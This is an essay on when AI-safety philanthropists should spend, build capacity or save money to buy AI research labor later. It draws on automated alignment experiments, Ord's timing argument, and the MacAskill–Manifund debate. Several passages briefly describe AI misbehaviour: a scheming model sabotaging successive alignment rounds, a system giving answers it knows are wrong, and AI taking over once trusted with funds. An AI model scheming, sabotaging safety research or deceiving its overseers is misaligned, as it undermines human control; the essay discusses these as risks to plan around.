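# Saving Money and Compute for a Time When AI Does Alignment Research

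## The choice between spending now, training people and saving

AI alignment research is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Foundations and individual donors fund part of it, and they have to choose when to spend as well as which projects to support. For most of the field's history, the timing depended on how many people were doing the research, how many more the field could train, and how much waiting would improve understanding of the problem. Now that AI systems can do research, donors can also save their money and pay AI systems to do the work later.

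A funder with $10 million could pay researchers this year to study, for example, how to detect deception in a language model. This is direct work, meaning research done now that is itself meant to make AI systems safer. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year with overheads (a round figure for illustration), the money buys 40 researcher-years, where a researcher-year is the work one skilled human researcher does in a year. The funder could instead put the money into capacity building, which means spending now on people, organizations and tools so that more or better work can happen later. One example is a fellowship program, whose fellows might be ready in two or three years. Or she could save the $10 million by investing it, then spend it later along with any returns.

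Saved money can also hire people, but the recent interest in saving comes from the prospect of AI labor, meaning research or other cognitive work done by AI systems and bought as model access or computing time. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment that puts a price on some of this labor. Nine copies of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the alignment problem of how to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. Two human researchers had spent seven days on it and recovered 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong one could reach. The nine copies reached 97% after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour. At that rate $10 million would buy some 450,000 hours, but these can't be assumed to equal hours of good human research. Anthropic had picked a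 problem with a single numerical score, which most alignment problems lack, and when its staff tried the best method on a production model they found no statistically significant improvement.

The saver also has to decide when to stop saving. The usual answer is crunch time, the period when AI greatly speeds up AI research but people can still control AI systems. How long that period lasts depends on takeoff speed, which is how long it takes to get from AI that automates AI research to AI far beyond human ability. Ajeya Cotra thinks it might be about twelve months, a figure she gave in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan* (2026). She led grantmaking for technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in 2024 and has since moved to the evaluation organization METR. In a ten-year takeoff, a funder could watch what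 the systems can do, make a few grants and correct her mistakes, but in a two-week takeoff she might not manage to spend any of the money in time.

### Using AI systems to align their successors

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes the central problem of alignment as how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent. Failures can be hard to detect. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a system whose confident answers withstand human scrutiny even though the system knows they are wrong. Researchers work on better ways to supervise training, on tests that search for bad behavior, and on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The large AI companies expect AI systems to do much of this work, partly because current training methods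 rely on people judging a model's output, and people will not be able to judge the output of systems far more capable than themselves. The other reason is the speed at which AI may advance. The DeepMind plan considers it plausible that automated research will set off a feedback loop of accelerating progress, leaving developers very little calendar time to notice problems and react, so AI systems may have to take on more of the safety work.

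In 2023, OpenAI set out to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and solve the main technical problems of alignment within four years. It promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 but kept the goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company now has an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher, which "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher", by March 2028. The document also says that OpenAI does not yet know how to get safely all the way to AI that improves itself and stays aligned.

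Google DeepMind is more guarded. Shah and colleagues write that their approach is not mainly aimed at building an AI system that does safety research, though developers could adapt it for that purpose. Still, Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the stated safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all give AI systems a growing role. As of that interview, none of the companies had committed to moving a specific share of AI labor from improving AI to making it safe.

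In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute describe the plan as a sequence of AI systems, numbered from Agent 0 upward. People first satisfy themselves that Agent 0 is not scheming, meaning that it is not covertly pursuing a goal of its own. Many copies of Agent 0 then work with human researchers on techniques for aligning Agent 1, and together they produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming, given all the evidence. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which joins the workforce that assesses Agent 2. Humans hand over more of the research in each round. The plan depends on Agent 0 not scheming, because a scheming Agent 0 could sabotage every later round. It also depends on each step being small enough that the present system can do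 the research needed to align the next one. Bowkis and colleagues expect trouble even without sabotage, because people are poor judges of some of the work.

Anthropic tried one such step on a small scale in 2026. It asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix alignment failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet gone through most of its usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours. The best one closed 65% of the distance to a perfect score on the alignment tests, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. So a weaker model can do a good part of the routine work of aligning a stronger one, at least where a test exists for the fault. Anthropic notes that these tests are only proxies for misalignment in real use, that some failures are too rare or too new to have a test, and that it did not check whether the gains would survive extensive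 further training on other tasks.

### Where the question came from

The question of timing is older than the prospect of buying AI labor. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) asked when a unit of work to reduce the risk of a distant catastrophe does the most good. His reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness: the further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and how best to tackle it. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer and then learn that the danger came from another part of AI, that policy mattered more, or that mainstream researchers were going to solve the problem anyway. She could not have known this in advance, but would have wasted less effort by working later.

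Ord set several effects against this. Changes of course and self-improvement are both worth more the sooner they come. By self-improvement he meant any lasting gain in ability that needs little upkeep, such as a degree taken at the start of a career or an early reform of how an organization runs. Another effect is growth, where labor now produces more labor later. Money invested in the stock market at a real return of a few percent a year buys twice as much labor after two or three decades. Recruiting people to a cause can do far better until the people most easily reached have joined, and Ord thought an early hour of it could well yield a hundred hours later. He also included serial depth, the need to finish one stage of research before the next can begin. He was least sure of this effect, and his examples from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

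Ord concluded from this that setting direction, improving skills and growing the field should come early, and that direct work on specific risks should come late. He found it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. These numbers don't come from a model, and he said that quantitative work might improve on his picture.

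He also allowed for some early direct research because it shows which risks are credible, gives the subject academic standing and helps with fundraising. A reader who replied in 2014 went further, arguing that people who do interesting research attract others who want to do research, while people who only talk about it attract talkers. This is a fair point, and it means our funder's first two options overlap, since a good paper this year may also be the best way to recruit researchers next year.

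Ord's advice assumed that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. He cited a survey of experts whose median answer put a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI at 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. OpenAI is now aiming for an automated researcher in 2028, which weakens both halves of his conclusion. Researchers can run experiments on systems much closer to the dangerous ones, so they are less nearsighted, and growth has fewer years in which to compound. The period for which he recommended growth and direction, "the next decade", also ended in 2024. When Toby Tremlett brought the essay back to the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026, he asked whether the past decade should have put more into community growth and less into research. One commenter thought it should have, arguing that the movement still had less talent and power than big problems demand.

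By 2021 some people in alignment were arguing for giving even more weight to the late years. They started from the claim that most alignment research will happen in the last few months or years before the deadline. Some called this period "final crunch time" to distinguish it from "crunch time", which had been used more loosely for the whole of this century. (Cotra and others now use the shorter phrase for the short period.) The work would also be different then, because researchers would have powerful systems to experiment on. They had none in 2021, which was one reason so much alignment research was theoretical.

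If the claim is right, the job until then is to prepare the people who will do the research. They will need to work close to the leading AI systems, or their findings will not get into what the companies deploy. They should study the relevant fields beforehand, because there will be no time to do so later. New research tools might appear every month, so they will have to learn them almost at once. They will also have to make hard decisions calmly under great pressure. Practical suggestions include rehearsals in which a team spends a day or a week acting as though a laboratory had just announced a breakthrough.

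### What automation adds

In both Ord's essay and the 2021 argument, someone has to find and train the later workers years ahead. A funder who expects AI systems to do research can instead keep the fellowship money invested and spend it on those systems once they are good enough. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money went to human salaries, and that in a few years most of it might go to buying access to AI models or renting the chips that run them. William MacAskill and Tom Davidson, of the research organization Forethought, argue in *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* that AI systems able to truly substitute for human workers would remove the hiring problem that makes organizations so hard to expand.

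Money can replace only some capacity building, though. At OpenAI, where researchers use AI agents every day, people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. The people doing this work had to learn how to do it. An organization's reputation and the trust among its staff have a lead time, meaning they take time to develop however much money a funder spends.

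Donors whose wealth is in shares of AI companies have promised large sums, so the choice between spending now, training people and saving has gone from theoretical to practical. Those who favor saving, including MacAskill and Davidson, think most philanthropic money should be spent during the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. Those who favor spending now include the funding platform Manifund, whose *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* argues that a large donor should give 30–50% of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, whereas a draft by MacAskill suggested 5%. Those who favor capacity building think money should go first to the people and organizations that will direct and check AI labor. The camps are closer than they appear from these percentages, because MacAskill, as Manifund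 quotes him, also thinks that spending now in order to give more effectively later will often look best. Manifund replies that such spending is hard to distinguish from ordinary giving.

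## The case for saving until AI can do the research

MacAskill and Davidson made the fullest case for saving in a podcast that Forethought released on 30 July 2026. They spoke informally about early-stage research. Forethought has also shared a draft by MacAskill with Manifund and a few others.

Proponents of saving argue that a large donor who invests now can expect her money to multiply before AI systems are good enough to do research. Once they are, she can buy their labor cheaply and in large quantities without recruiting anyone. She doesn't need to spend everything before human-level AI arrives, because some of the most useful spending only becomes possible afterwards. They conclude that she should spend most of her money during the intelligence explosion.

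A donor can reject part of this argument and still want to save. She may expect only ordinary investment returns but want to wait until AI labor is cheap. Or, if she doubts that AI systems will replace researchers, she may still buy shares in AI companies and use the profits to hire more people later.

### How much the money might grow

MacAskill and Davidson think a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously should expect to multiply her money, plausibly 10- to 100-fold. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If AI systems come to do much of the world's work, the companies that own them and the firms that supply their chips and power could earn much of the world's income. Someone who bought shares in them before other investors saw this coming would gain as prices rose.

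The funder with $10 million would then have $100 million at the low end and $1 billion at the high end. Growing tenfold in five years requires a return of 58% a year, and growing a hundredfold requires about 150%. Ord assumed a few percent a year in his essay. Even at the low end, the funder could pay for 400 researcher-years at today's salaries instead of 40, if she could find the people.

The donor can earn returns like these only if other investors underestimate AI. If they already expect what she expects, share prices reflect it, and she earns an ordinary return for the risk she takes. MacAskill and Davidson think investors don't seem to have priced in the coming growth. The donor also has to be right about who will profit from it, since competition could pass most of the gains on to customers, and governments could tax profits heavily.

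Another reason for a donor who worries about AI to hold shares in AI companies is that they should pay most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI labor is good and the danger is close. If progress stalls, she loses money but has more years to pay human researchers. Manifund's main objection is that many other donors hold the same shares, so their giving would grow along with hers.

### What AI labor would change

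The price of research matters as much as the return on the savings. Suppose, for illustration, that by the time our funder spends her money, AI labor equal to a researcher-year costs $25,000, a tenth of the human price. Her $10 million would buy 400 researcher-years even if it had earned nothing, and 4,000 if it had grown tenfold. The two gains multiply, so even if she is wrong about one of them, she could still buy far more than the 40 researcher-years she can buy today.

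At present an organization can't turn ten times the budget into ten times the research. Few people do alignment research well, and most of them already have jobs. New recruits need training and a manager's time, and an organization that hires quickly usually has to accept weaker candidates. MacAskill and Davidson argue that AI that can truly substitute for human labor would remove this limit. Once one copy of a system does a job well, a funder can add a thousand more by paying for the computing power. Anthropic ran nine copies of Claude on its research problem and could have run ninety without hiring anyone.

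AI systems that can do only part of the research would loosen the limit but not remove it. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, a staff of fixed size can produce at most ten times as much as before, however much AI labor the donor buys. To produce more than that, the organization has to hire again. To remove the limit, AI systems would also have to choose the questions, coordinate one another and judge the results.

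Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Three types of automated alignment work*, also from Forethought, suggests where money might replace people sooner. He distinguishes making a particular AI system more aligned, designing and running experiments, and conceptual research, which uses theory and judgment to work out what people should aim for and how to get there. Anthropic's two trials covered an experimental problem and the repair of a particular model, so neither is evidence that AI systems can do conceptual research. A donor who thinks alignment mostly lacks good concepts therefore has less reason to expect that money will soon be able to replace people.

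MacAskill and Davidson also expect relative prices to shift as thinking becomes abundant. Drug trials would still need patients and machine-learning experiments would still need chips, so these would make up more of the cost of research. The two expect a window of "crazy philanthropic bargains" for anyone who adapts faster than large institutions. They argue, for example, that the patent system would stop making sense. A patent lets an inventor charge monopoly prices for about twenty years to compensate for the cost and risk of inventing. If AI systems made inventing cheap, the public would be paying those prices to reward inventors who had spent and risked little, and a donor might do better to pay for the research herself and give away the results.

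Companies will mostly use AI labor for whatever earns them money, so a donor can do good by directing it elsewhere. Forethought calls speeding up chosen fields in this way "differential intellectual development." MacAskill and Davidson's candidates include biodefense, information security and AI interpretability, as well as neglected armchair subjects such as population ethics (how to compare futures with different numbers of people) and social choice theory (how groups can turn their members' preferences into decisions). Armchair subjects need little besides thought, so their cost would fall furthest. But they also lack experiments that could expose a wrong answer, so the donor would find it hard to tell whether the work was good.

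### Why human-level AI need not be a deadline

Some donors assume that their money will stop mattering once AI is advanced enough. Michael Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, assumes this will happen at the singularity, when AI transforms the world beyond recognition, and he wants to give away an equal amount every year until then. Ignoring investment returns, he would give a tenth of his savings each year if he knew the singularity was ten years away. Since he doesn't know the date, he built a model to choose the rate.

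MacAskill and Davidson reject the hard deadline. MacAskill's earlier paper with Moorhouse, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), describes how AI that speeds up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, leaving people to face a rapid series of decisions that are hard to reverse. The paper's examples include new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, races to grab resources in space, and digital beings who deserve moral consideration. A donor who had already spent everything would have no money left to address any of them. She would also have picked her projects before seeing which problems came first, the nearsightedness that Ord warned about.

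In the July conversation, MacAskill and Davidson also discuss how to keep superintelligent advice on health, money and strategy from reaching only a small elite. A donor could hardly buy such advice for other people before the AI systems exist.

But a donor can spend well during an intelligence explosion only if it lasts a while. Davidson and Daniel Eth argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that automating AI research could set off a runaway feedback loop even if nobody added any chips. Training a new system takes months and experiments take a lot of compute, which could slow the loop, but they think developers may find ways around both obstacles. In another Forethought paper, Davidson concludes that shortages of training data would slow the explosion but not prevent it.

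Ord's later paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* examines growth so fast that capability would, on paper, become infinite at a finite date. He finds this harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes would have to shrink rapidly toward zero. He also finds that growth can be faster than exponential without capability becoming infinite at any finite date. This is mildly good news for savers, but it leaves open whether they would have years or only months.

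The argument that donors face no deadline is also weaker for alignment than for philanthropy in general. A donor who wants poor people to have good medical advice from AI can still pay for it years after human-level AI arrives. A donor who wants to keep AI systems under human control has to succeed before the first uncontrollable system appears, and any money she has left after that won't help. She may not know the date until it is very close.

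### What MacAskill would still spend now

MacAskill wants donors to keep giving in the meantime. Manifund quotes him dividing philanthropy into three categories: giving to whatever the donor would have supported otherwise, investing to give more in the coming years, and, his favorite, spending now in ways that let the donor give more money, faster and more effectively, at the crucial time.

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, offers some ideas for this preparatory spending. They want to speed up the development of AI tools that improve human judgment, help groups coordinate or deal with specific risks. They suggest investing in the data AI systems need for these tasks, making the tools easier to adopt, and securing computing power for the most important research. They accept that general AI progress limits how much this can achieve,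 but think even a small speedup could be decisive. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that people can't leave every challenge of an intelligence explosion to later AI systems, and that some preparation has to happen now.

For ordinary giving, MacAskill would fund the good opportunities that already exist, which he estimates at "maybe on the order of like hundreds of millions per year". The figure of 5% by the end of 2029 comes from Manifund's account of his draft, so it may not be his settled view.

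A donor with $10 billion to give would spend $500 million by the end of 2029 at MacAskill's rate. At 40%, the middle of Manifund's 30–50% range, she would spend $4 billion. If the rest then grew tenfold, she would have $95 billion left at MacAskill's rate and $60 billion at Manifund's. She has to judge whether an extra $3.5 billion spent by 2029 would do more good than an extra $35 billion spent later. If the money only doubled, she would have just $7 billion extra to spend later, and spending early would look much better. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on the expected return.

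### The doubts MacAskill and Davidson raise themselves

MacAskill's main worry is that giving away a lot of money well may depend on what Forethought calls "serial real-world learning". A donor makes a grant, sees what comes of it, and does better with the next one. AI labor could help her write plans and study the results, but it couldn't make a two-year trial finish in a week. If she needs five rounds of grants to learn how to spend $1 billion a year, and each round takes a year, she has to start five years ahead. MacAskill thinks his whole argument might fail if this kind of learning is the bottleneck.

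Ord's serial depth is a version of the same problem, and he guessed that it justified a head start of only a couple of years. But he was thinking about research, where a careful reader can catch many mistakes before anyone acts on them. A donor trying to build institutions or change policy may have to wait for other people to respond, so she could need a longer head start.

MacAskill and Davidson also say that when a donor spends very fast, the money may attract grifters or distort the field, as researchers turn to whatever she seems to want. AI labor could make both problems worse, since applicants could produce convincing proposals with almost no effort. The donor could use AI systems to screen the applications, but then she would have to trust their judgment about work she can't easily assess herself.

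A richer world might also offer donors fewer good opportunities. If an intelligence explosion makes governments and ordinary people much wealthier, they may solve many of the problems that donors pay for now, and new donors may fund work on the rest. This conflicts with the expectation that donors will find bargains, but both could be true for different problems. For example, a donor might find little left to do about poverty but a great deal to do about the treatment of digital minds.

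They also worry that a donor's values may drift over a long period of saving, and they think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

### Cotra's version

Cotra had proposed something similar several months earlier, without relying on extraordinary investment returns. 80,000 Hours recorded her interview in October 2025 and published it in February 2026. She sees a pretty good chance that by 2050 the world will differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers. According to the podcast Cognitive Revolution, she came third among more than 400 participants in a 2025 survey of AI predictions. That is some reason to listen to her on the pace of AI, although the survey covered a much shorter period than her prediction for 2050 does.

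She starts from the AI companies' plan to use AI labor for protective work, in which she includes alignment research and defenses against biological and cyber attacks. A foundation can do the same on a smaller scale with its own money. Most grant money has gone to salaries, so she thinks foundations should shift toward paying for inference, which means running a trained model.

She singles out crunch time because she expects AI help to be most valuable just before events move too fast for people to manage. AI systems will be able to do more by then than earlier ones, though they will be harder to supervise. Later systems could do far more still, but people might be unable to control them or to tell whether their work was honest. Protective work is also most urgent during crunch time, because the systems that could help with it will also be helping to build more dangerous ones.

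The plan works only if this period lasts at least six to twelve months. Even with AI labor, people need time to agree on what to do, run experiments and apply the results. A new method for training models safely has no effect until companies use it, and a better defense against pandemics may need factories.

People also have to notice that the period has begun. Cotra warns that the most dangerous progress might stay secret inside the companies. A foundation could then learn of it only several months later, when half of a twelve-month window might already be gone. Another worry in 80,000 Hours' summary is that government agencies might fail to interpret the evidence fast enough, or to build the common knowledge they would need to sound an alarm. Common knowledge means that everyone involved knows of the danger and knows that the others know too. Without it, each may wait for someone else to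 act.

Cotra's other condition is that the AI systems are good at more than AI research. Companies have strong reasons to automate their own work first. If the resulting systems were brilliant at machine learning but mediocre at biology, security or policy, they would speed up AI progress but not most of the work on defenses. Some alignment research is similar enough to ordinary machine learning that it would speed up too, so this condition matters more for other protective work.

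The results may also be hard to trust. Cotra wants researchers to combine alignment techniques, interpretability and control (methods for getting useful work out of AI systems that might be working against their users). Checking everything slows the work down, as she told 80,000 Hours, but if people stop checking before they have good reason to trust the systems, they may give them the power to take over. A funder could therefore buy a lot of AI labor during crunch time and get little safe use out of it, unless someone had worked out these methods beforehand.

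Cotra wants foundations to increase their spending on inference gradually rather than hold their money until crunch time begins. Our funder might put a tenth of her grants into it this year, a quarter next year and half the year after, adjusting as she saw what the systems could do. (These proportions are illustrative, not Cotra's.) By the time the systems were excellent, the funder would know which tasks they did well and which people could manage them. She also wouldn't have to identify the start of crunch time correctly, which could be very hard if companies kept their progress secret. Cotra thinks that in the meantime people should concentrate on work with an inherently long lead time.

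### Where the two proposals differ

Cotra, MacAskill and Davidson all expect AI to take over much of the work that grants now pay people to do, and they think money will be especially valuable while AI is speeding up AI research. They agree that some preparation has to come first. Their arguments also depend on outside buyers having access to good AI systems during that period, which AI companies may not allow.

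Investment returns matter far more to MacAskill and Davidson's argument than to Cotra's proposal. If AI shares did no better than the rest of the market, MacAskill and Davidson would lose one of their main reasons for holding back so much money. Cotra's proposal would hardly change, because it depends on AI labor becoming a better purchase than human labor. A foundation could follow it while spending the same amount every year, by shifting that spending from human labor to AI labor.

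Cotra also has a different period in mind from MacAskill and Davidson. She is concerned with perhaps a year in which people still have control and could use AI labor to keep it. MacAskill and Davidson have broader goals, including wide access to AI advice and progress in moral philosophy, and donors could pursue some of these long after human-level AI arrives. People who care mainly about alignment should therefore give more weight to Cotra's timing, even if they accept MacAskill and Davidson's view of investment returns.

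The choice matters most if crunch time is short. A donor who had spent 5% of her money and was waiting for better systems might have only weeks to use the other 95%. A donor who had followed Cotra would have spent more on weaker systems and got less research per dollar, but she would already have some results and people who knew how to use the new systems. If crunch time lasted several years, the donor who had saved would have time to learn and a much larger budget.

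## The case for spending now

Manifund replied to MacAskill on 7 August 2026, eight days after Forethought released the podcast. It accepts that AI shares could do extremely well over the next few years, but points out that the people who will fund the same causes already own such shares. Few donors both expect the singularity in 2029 and keep all their money in cash. Many have promised to give away wealth in Anthropic or OpenAI that they can't yet sell. Manifund argues that once they can sell it, philanthropic funding will grow faster than any one donor's investments.

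### When every donor's shares rise

Manifund imagines a donor with $1 billion. If she gives it away this year, she might provide half of the $2 billion in total philanthropic funding. If she waits for her money to grow tenfold, she will have $10 billion. But by then, other donors will be able to sell their shares, which will also have grown tenfold. Those shares would fund $100 billion a year in donations at today's prices, so they will fund $1 trillion a year, and her $10 billion will be 1% of the total.

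She ends up providing 1% of the funding whether the shares double or rise a hundredfold, because the return multiplies her money and the pool alike. Her fraction of the funding falls because the other donors become able to sell. To provide half of it again, she would need $1 trillion of her own, which would require a thousandfold return while everyone else's money grew tenfold.

Manifund doesn't explain where its figure of $100 billion a year comes from, and the figure may be too high. The newsletter The Counterfactual puts the OpenAI Foundation's equity at $180 billion, which would last less than two years at that rate, and much of the new money will presumably go to causes unrelated to AI. If donors had only $10 billion a year available for the causes she cares about, the pool would grow to $100 billion, and her share would still fall from half to about a tenth. MacAskill and Davidson also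 take the problem seriously, since Forethought lists "crowding out by new money" among the considerations against their case.

The idea that a saver only adds to a larger future pool predates these fortunes. In an online exchange some years ago about when to work on alignment, one participant argued that funding would be plentiful once the danger became obvious. An extra dollar would then do little good, because funders would find it just as hard as before to turn money into qualified researchers. AI systems able to replace researchers would remove that difficulty. Manifund's version is based on how much money other donors will have, so it doesn't depend on a shortage of researchers, but it still requires a reason why a larger pool would make the saver's money less useful.

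### Whether impact depends on a donor's share

Manifund's reason is an assumption, which it calls "the simple model," that a donor's impact is proportional to her percentage of philanthropic funding. If total funding is F, an extra dollar is worth 1/F, and the total good done grows with the logarithm of F. Going from $500 billion to $1 trillion therefore does as much good as going from $1 billion to $2 billion, and each doubling of total funding halves the value of an extra dollar.

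This is a reasonable guess about organizations staffed by people. Zach Stein-Perlman researches priorities for longtermist philanthropy, which aims to improve the very long-run future. He expects doubling the rate of spending on AI safety nonprofits to roughly halve the value of an extra dollar, as the simple model implies. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* (2026) also somewhat supports the model, warning that the new money will arrive faster than anyone can currently absorb it.

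The model fails if donors find something that can absorb far more money before the value of an extra dollar falls much. In Manifund's example, the donor has ten times as much to spend if she waits, while the pool of money grows from $2 billion to $1 trillion, or about nine doublings. Waiting reduces her impact by 98% if each doubling halves the value of an extra dollar, but increases it if each doubling lowers that value by less than about 23%. AI labor might absorb that much money, because a thousand copies of an AI researcher working on separate problems could each be worth nearly as much as the first. They would be worth much less if they all had to wait for the same experiments or for the same few people to read their results.

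The model also fits contests better than research. A candidate's advertising does less for her when her opponent doubles his, but a good method for detecting deception in a model is just as useful however much others spend on other work. Other donors also make a donor's money less useful only if they want to pay for the same things. People who made their fortunes from AI shares may fund plenty of technical safety research and very little campaigning for a pause in AI development. A donor who wants a pause might find almost as few others funding that work in 2029 as now, though by then it may be too late to campaign for one.

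Even this year, supplying half of the funding would produce less than half of the results. Stein-Perlman estimates that a year of work by the whole nonprofit AI safety field is worth about as much as $50 billion in extra funding. By this estimate, if the field spends $1 billion to $2 billion a year, its average dollar does 25 to 50 times as much good as an extra dollar would, because the best projects already have funding. He has also described the gap as only severalfold, so these estimates are very rough. But both suggest that adding a billion dollars today would do less than Manifund's example implies.

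### Who would control the money later

Manifund quotes MacAskill as saying that a donor could eventually "offload" the running of her foundation to "some aligned AI". It replies that waiting for better AI and then handing it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. Manifund would rather spend now and expand the use of AI for good while people still have some power and some control over AI. AI systems can't yet replace people at everything, but they can already do many tasks.

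This is a strong objection to handing an AI system money meant for alignment. A foundation should not let the system run its grantmaking until there is good reason to trust it, and by then someone must have solved much of the problem the money was for. If nobody has, the foundation may be giving its money to a system that is working against it. A saver can avoid this by keeping people in charge and buying AI labor only for research they can check, which is close to what Cotra proposes. But the saver still has to find and keep those people.

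A saver's values may also drift. MacAskill and Davidson discuss safeguards, such as irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation bound by a constitution. This should protect the donor's purpose, but the trustees would have to follow rules written before anyone knew what the intelligence explosion would be like. Strict rules would remove some of the flexibility that made waiting attractive.

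### Opportunities that won't wait

Manifund sees little difference between ordinary giving and MacAskill's preparatory spending, because a grant made now can start an organization that can use more money in a few years, and the funder can see what worked before making the next grant. Manifund also doubts that donors do well when they quickly go from small gifts to huge ones. Its classic example of such a donor is the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott, but it doesn't assess her grants, so this doubt is more of a hunch than a finding. MacAskill's own worry about serial real-world learning is a better reason to share the doubt.

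Some projects are slow for physical reasons. Commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Manifund's reply, the user Denkenberger mentioned growing plants in simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories. Denkenberger expects the risks of nuclear war and pandemics to be much higher near the arrival of human-level AI, so the world needs the results well before then.

Manifund thinks it would be extremely valuable to have wise leaders in charge of the American government during the intelligence explosion. It expects spending on the 2026 US election to reach $20 billion, and on the 2028 election to be a lot higher. Elections have fixed dates, so a donor who is still saving in November 2028 will have missed the chance to affect who is president for the next four years, when the intelligence explosion may happen.

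The $20 billion is evidence that politics can absorb a lot of money, but an extra dollar may not achieve much there. In Manifund's model, a donor who added $1 billion would have about 5% of the influence that money buys, compared with half in its example about philanthropy. Individual races may be better value. Stein-Perlman once named the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the state's AI safety law, as his favorite donation opportunity. He rated some unpublished recommendations lower, but still about four times as good as his favorite ordinary nonprofits. But large donors can use only a little of their money this way, because American law limits what one person can give to a candidate and bars charitable foundations from giving to candidates at all.

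Manifund brings up elections to dispute MacAskill's estimate that current opportunities can absorb only some hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It also suggests, half-jokingly, buying Hampshire College, a small college in Massachusetts, and giving $100 million to Manifund's own regranting program, which lets selected people make grants with donors' money. Manifund has an obvious interest in the second suggestion. A donor could spend the money quickly in these ways, but Manifund doesn't show that doing so would do more good than buying AI labor later.

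### Money that arrives too late

In *AI #181* (August 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter about AI, calls MacAskill's position on saving "bonkers" and says that anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend their philanthropic money as quickly as possible to make it go well. He argues that if the explosion goes badly, the saved money will come too late, because everyone will be dead or humanity will have already lost, and that if it goes well, funding will be abundant and the chances to make a big difference will be gone. He does not object to people saving for their own use, or hedging so that they have something to spend in different possible futures.

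Mowshowitz's argument works well against saving until the outcome is settled. But MacAskill and Davidson want donors to spend most of the money during the explosion, when the outcome may still be undecided. Mowshowitz also needs to show that money can do little during that period, and his few sentences on the subject don't discuss the period separately. The shorter the period, the more likely he is to be right.

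The date in MacAskill's draft is harder to defend. If OpenAI met its March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher and an intelligence explosion followed within a few months, a donor who had planned to spend only 5% of her money before the end of 2029 would still be holding the rest during the period she had been saving for. MacAskill would presumably tell her to change her plan, but she would have to notice in time that she needed to.

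Mowshowitz adds that investing in AI would, if anything, speed up the problem the donor wants to solve. The effect depends on what she buys. If an AI company sells her new shares, it can spend her money on chips and staff. If she buys existing shares from another investor, the company gets nothing directly, although a higher share price makes it easier to raise money later. Some investors who care about safety reply that the leading companies would have no trouble raising money without them.

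Our funder's $10 million would have a negligible effect on the pace of AI, but the effect could be significant for donors with tens of billions. Owning the shares could also distort any donor's judgment, because she would have a reason to hope for an AI boom and play down the danger.

### What the donor is trying to achieve

Denkenberger quoted Mowshowitz on the forum and remarked that MacAskill hardly talks about risk in the podcast. Carol N, who had posted Manifund's reply there, replied that MacAskill thinks some futures in which humanity survives are enormously better than others. On that view, steering toward the best of them is worth much more than making survival more likely. A donor who agrees will worry relatively less about catastrophe and may see more clearly how to influence the future once the intelligence explosion has begun.

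Forethought defends a similar view in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that people who care equally about all times should make it their only priority to reduce existential risks, which are threats of human extinction or some comparable permanent loss. Forethought replies that this would be justified if likely futures were either extremely good or nearly worthless, but that people can do a great deal to improve the long-term future in other ways.

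A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the average surviving future is a tenth as good as the best possible one. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point then adds 0.1% of the value of the best future. Raising the average quality of surviving futures from 10% to 11% of the best adds 0.8%, which is eight times as much. But if every surviving future were close to the best, the extra point of survival would add nearly 1%, and there would be little room to improve the quality of those futures.

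This explains why MacAskill is more patient than Mowshowitz, but it gives little reason to save money meant for alignment, because alignment work still has a deadline. Someone who cares mainly about how good the future is may also need to spend soon, because companies and governments could decide early in the explosion who will hold power and what values AI systems will have.

### Spending more now and saving most of it

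Stein-Perlman thinks the field is spending too little now, even though he thinks saved money could be put to good use later. He agrees with MacAskill that funders can end up with more money for philanthropy by investing in AI. He also thinks that buying computing power during an intelligence explosion, for AI labor and for experiments, could make good use of tens of billions of dollars. He tentatively expects he would spend most of the money this way if he were in charge of all AI safety philanthropy.

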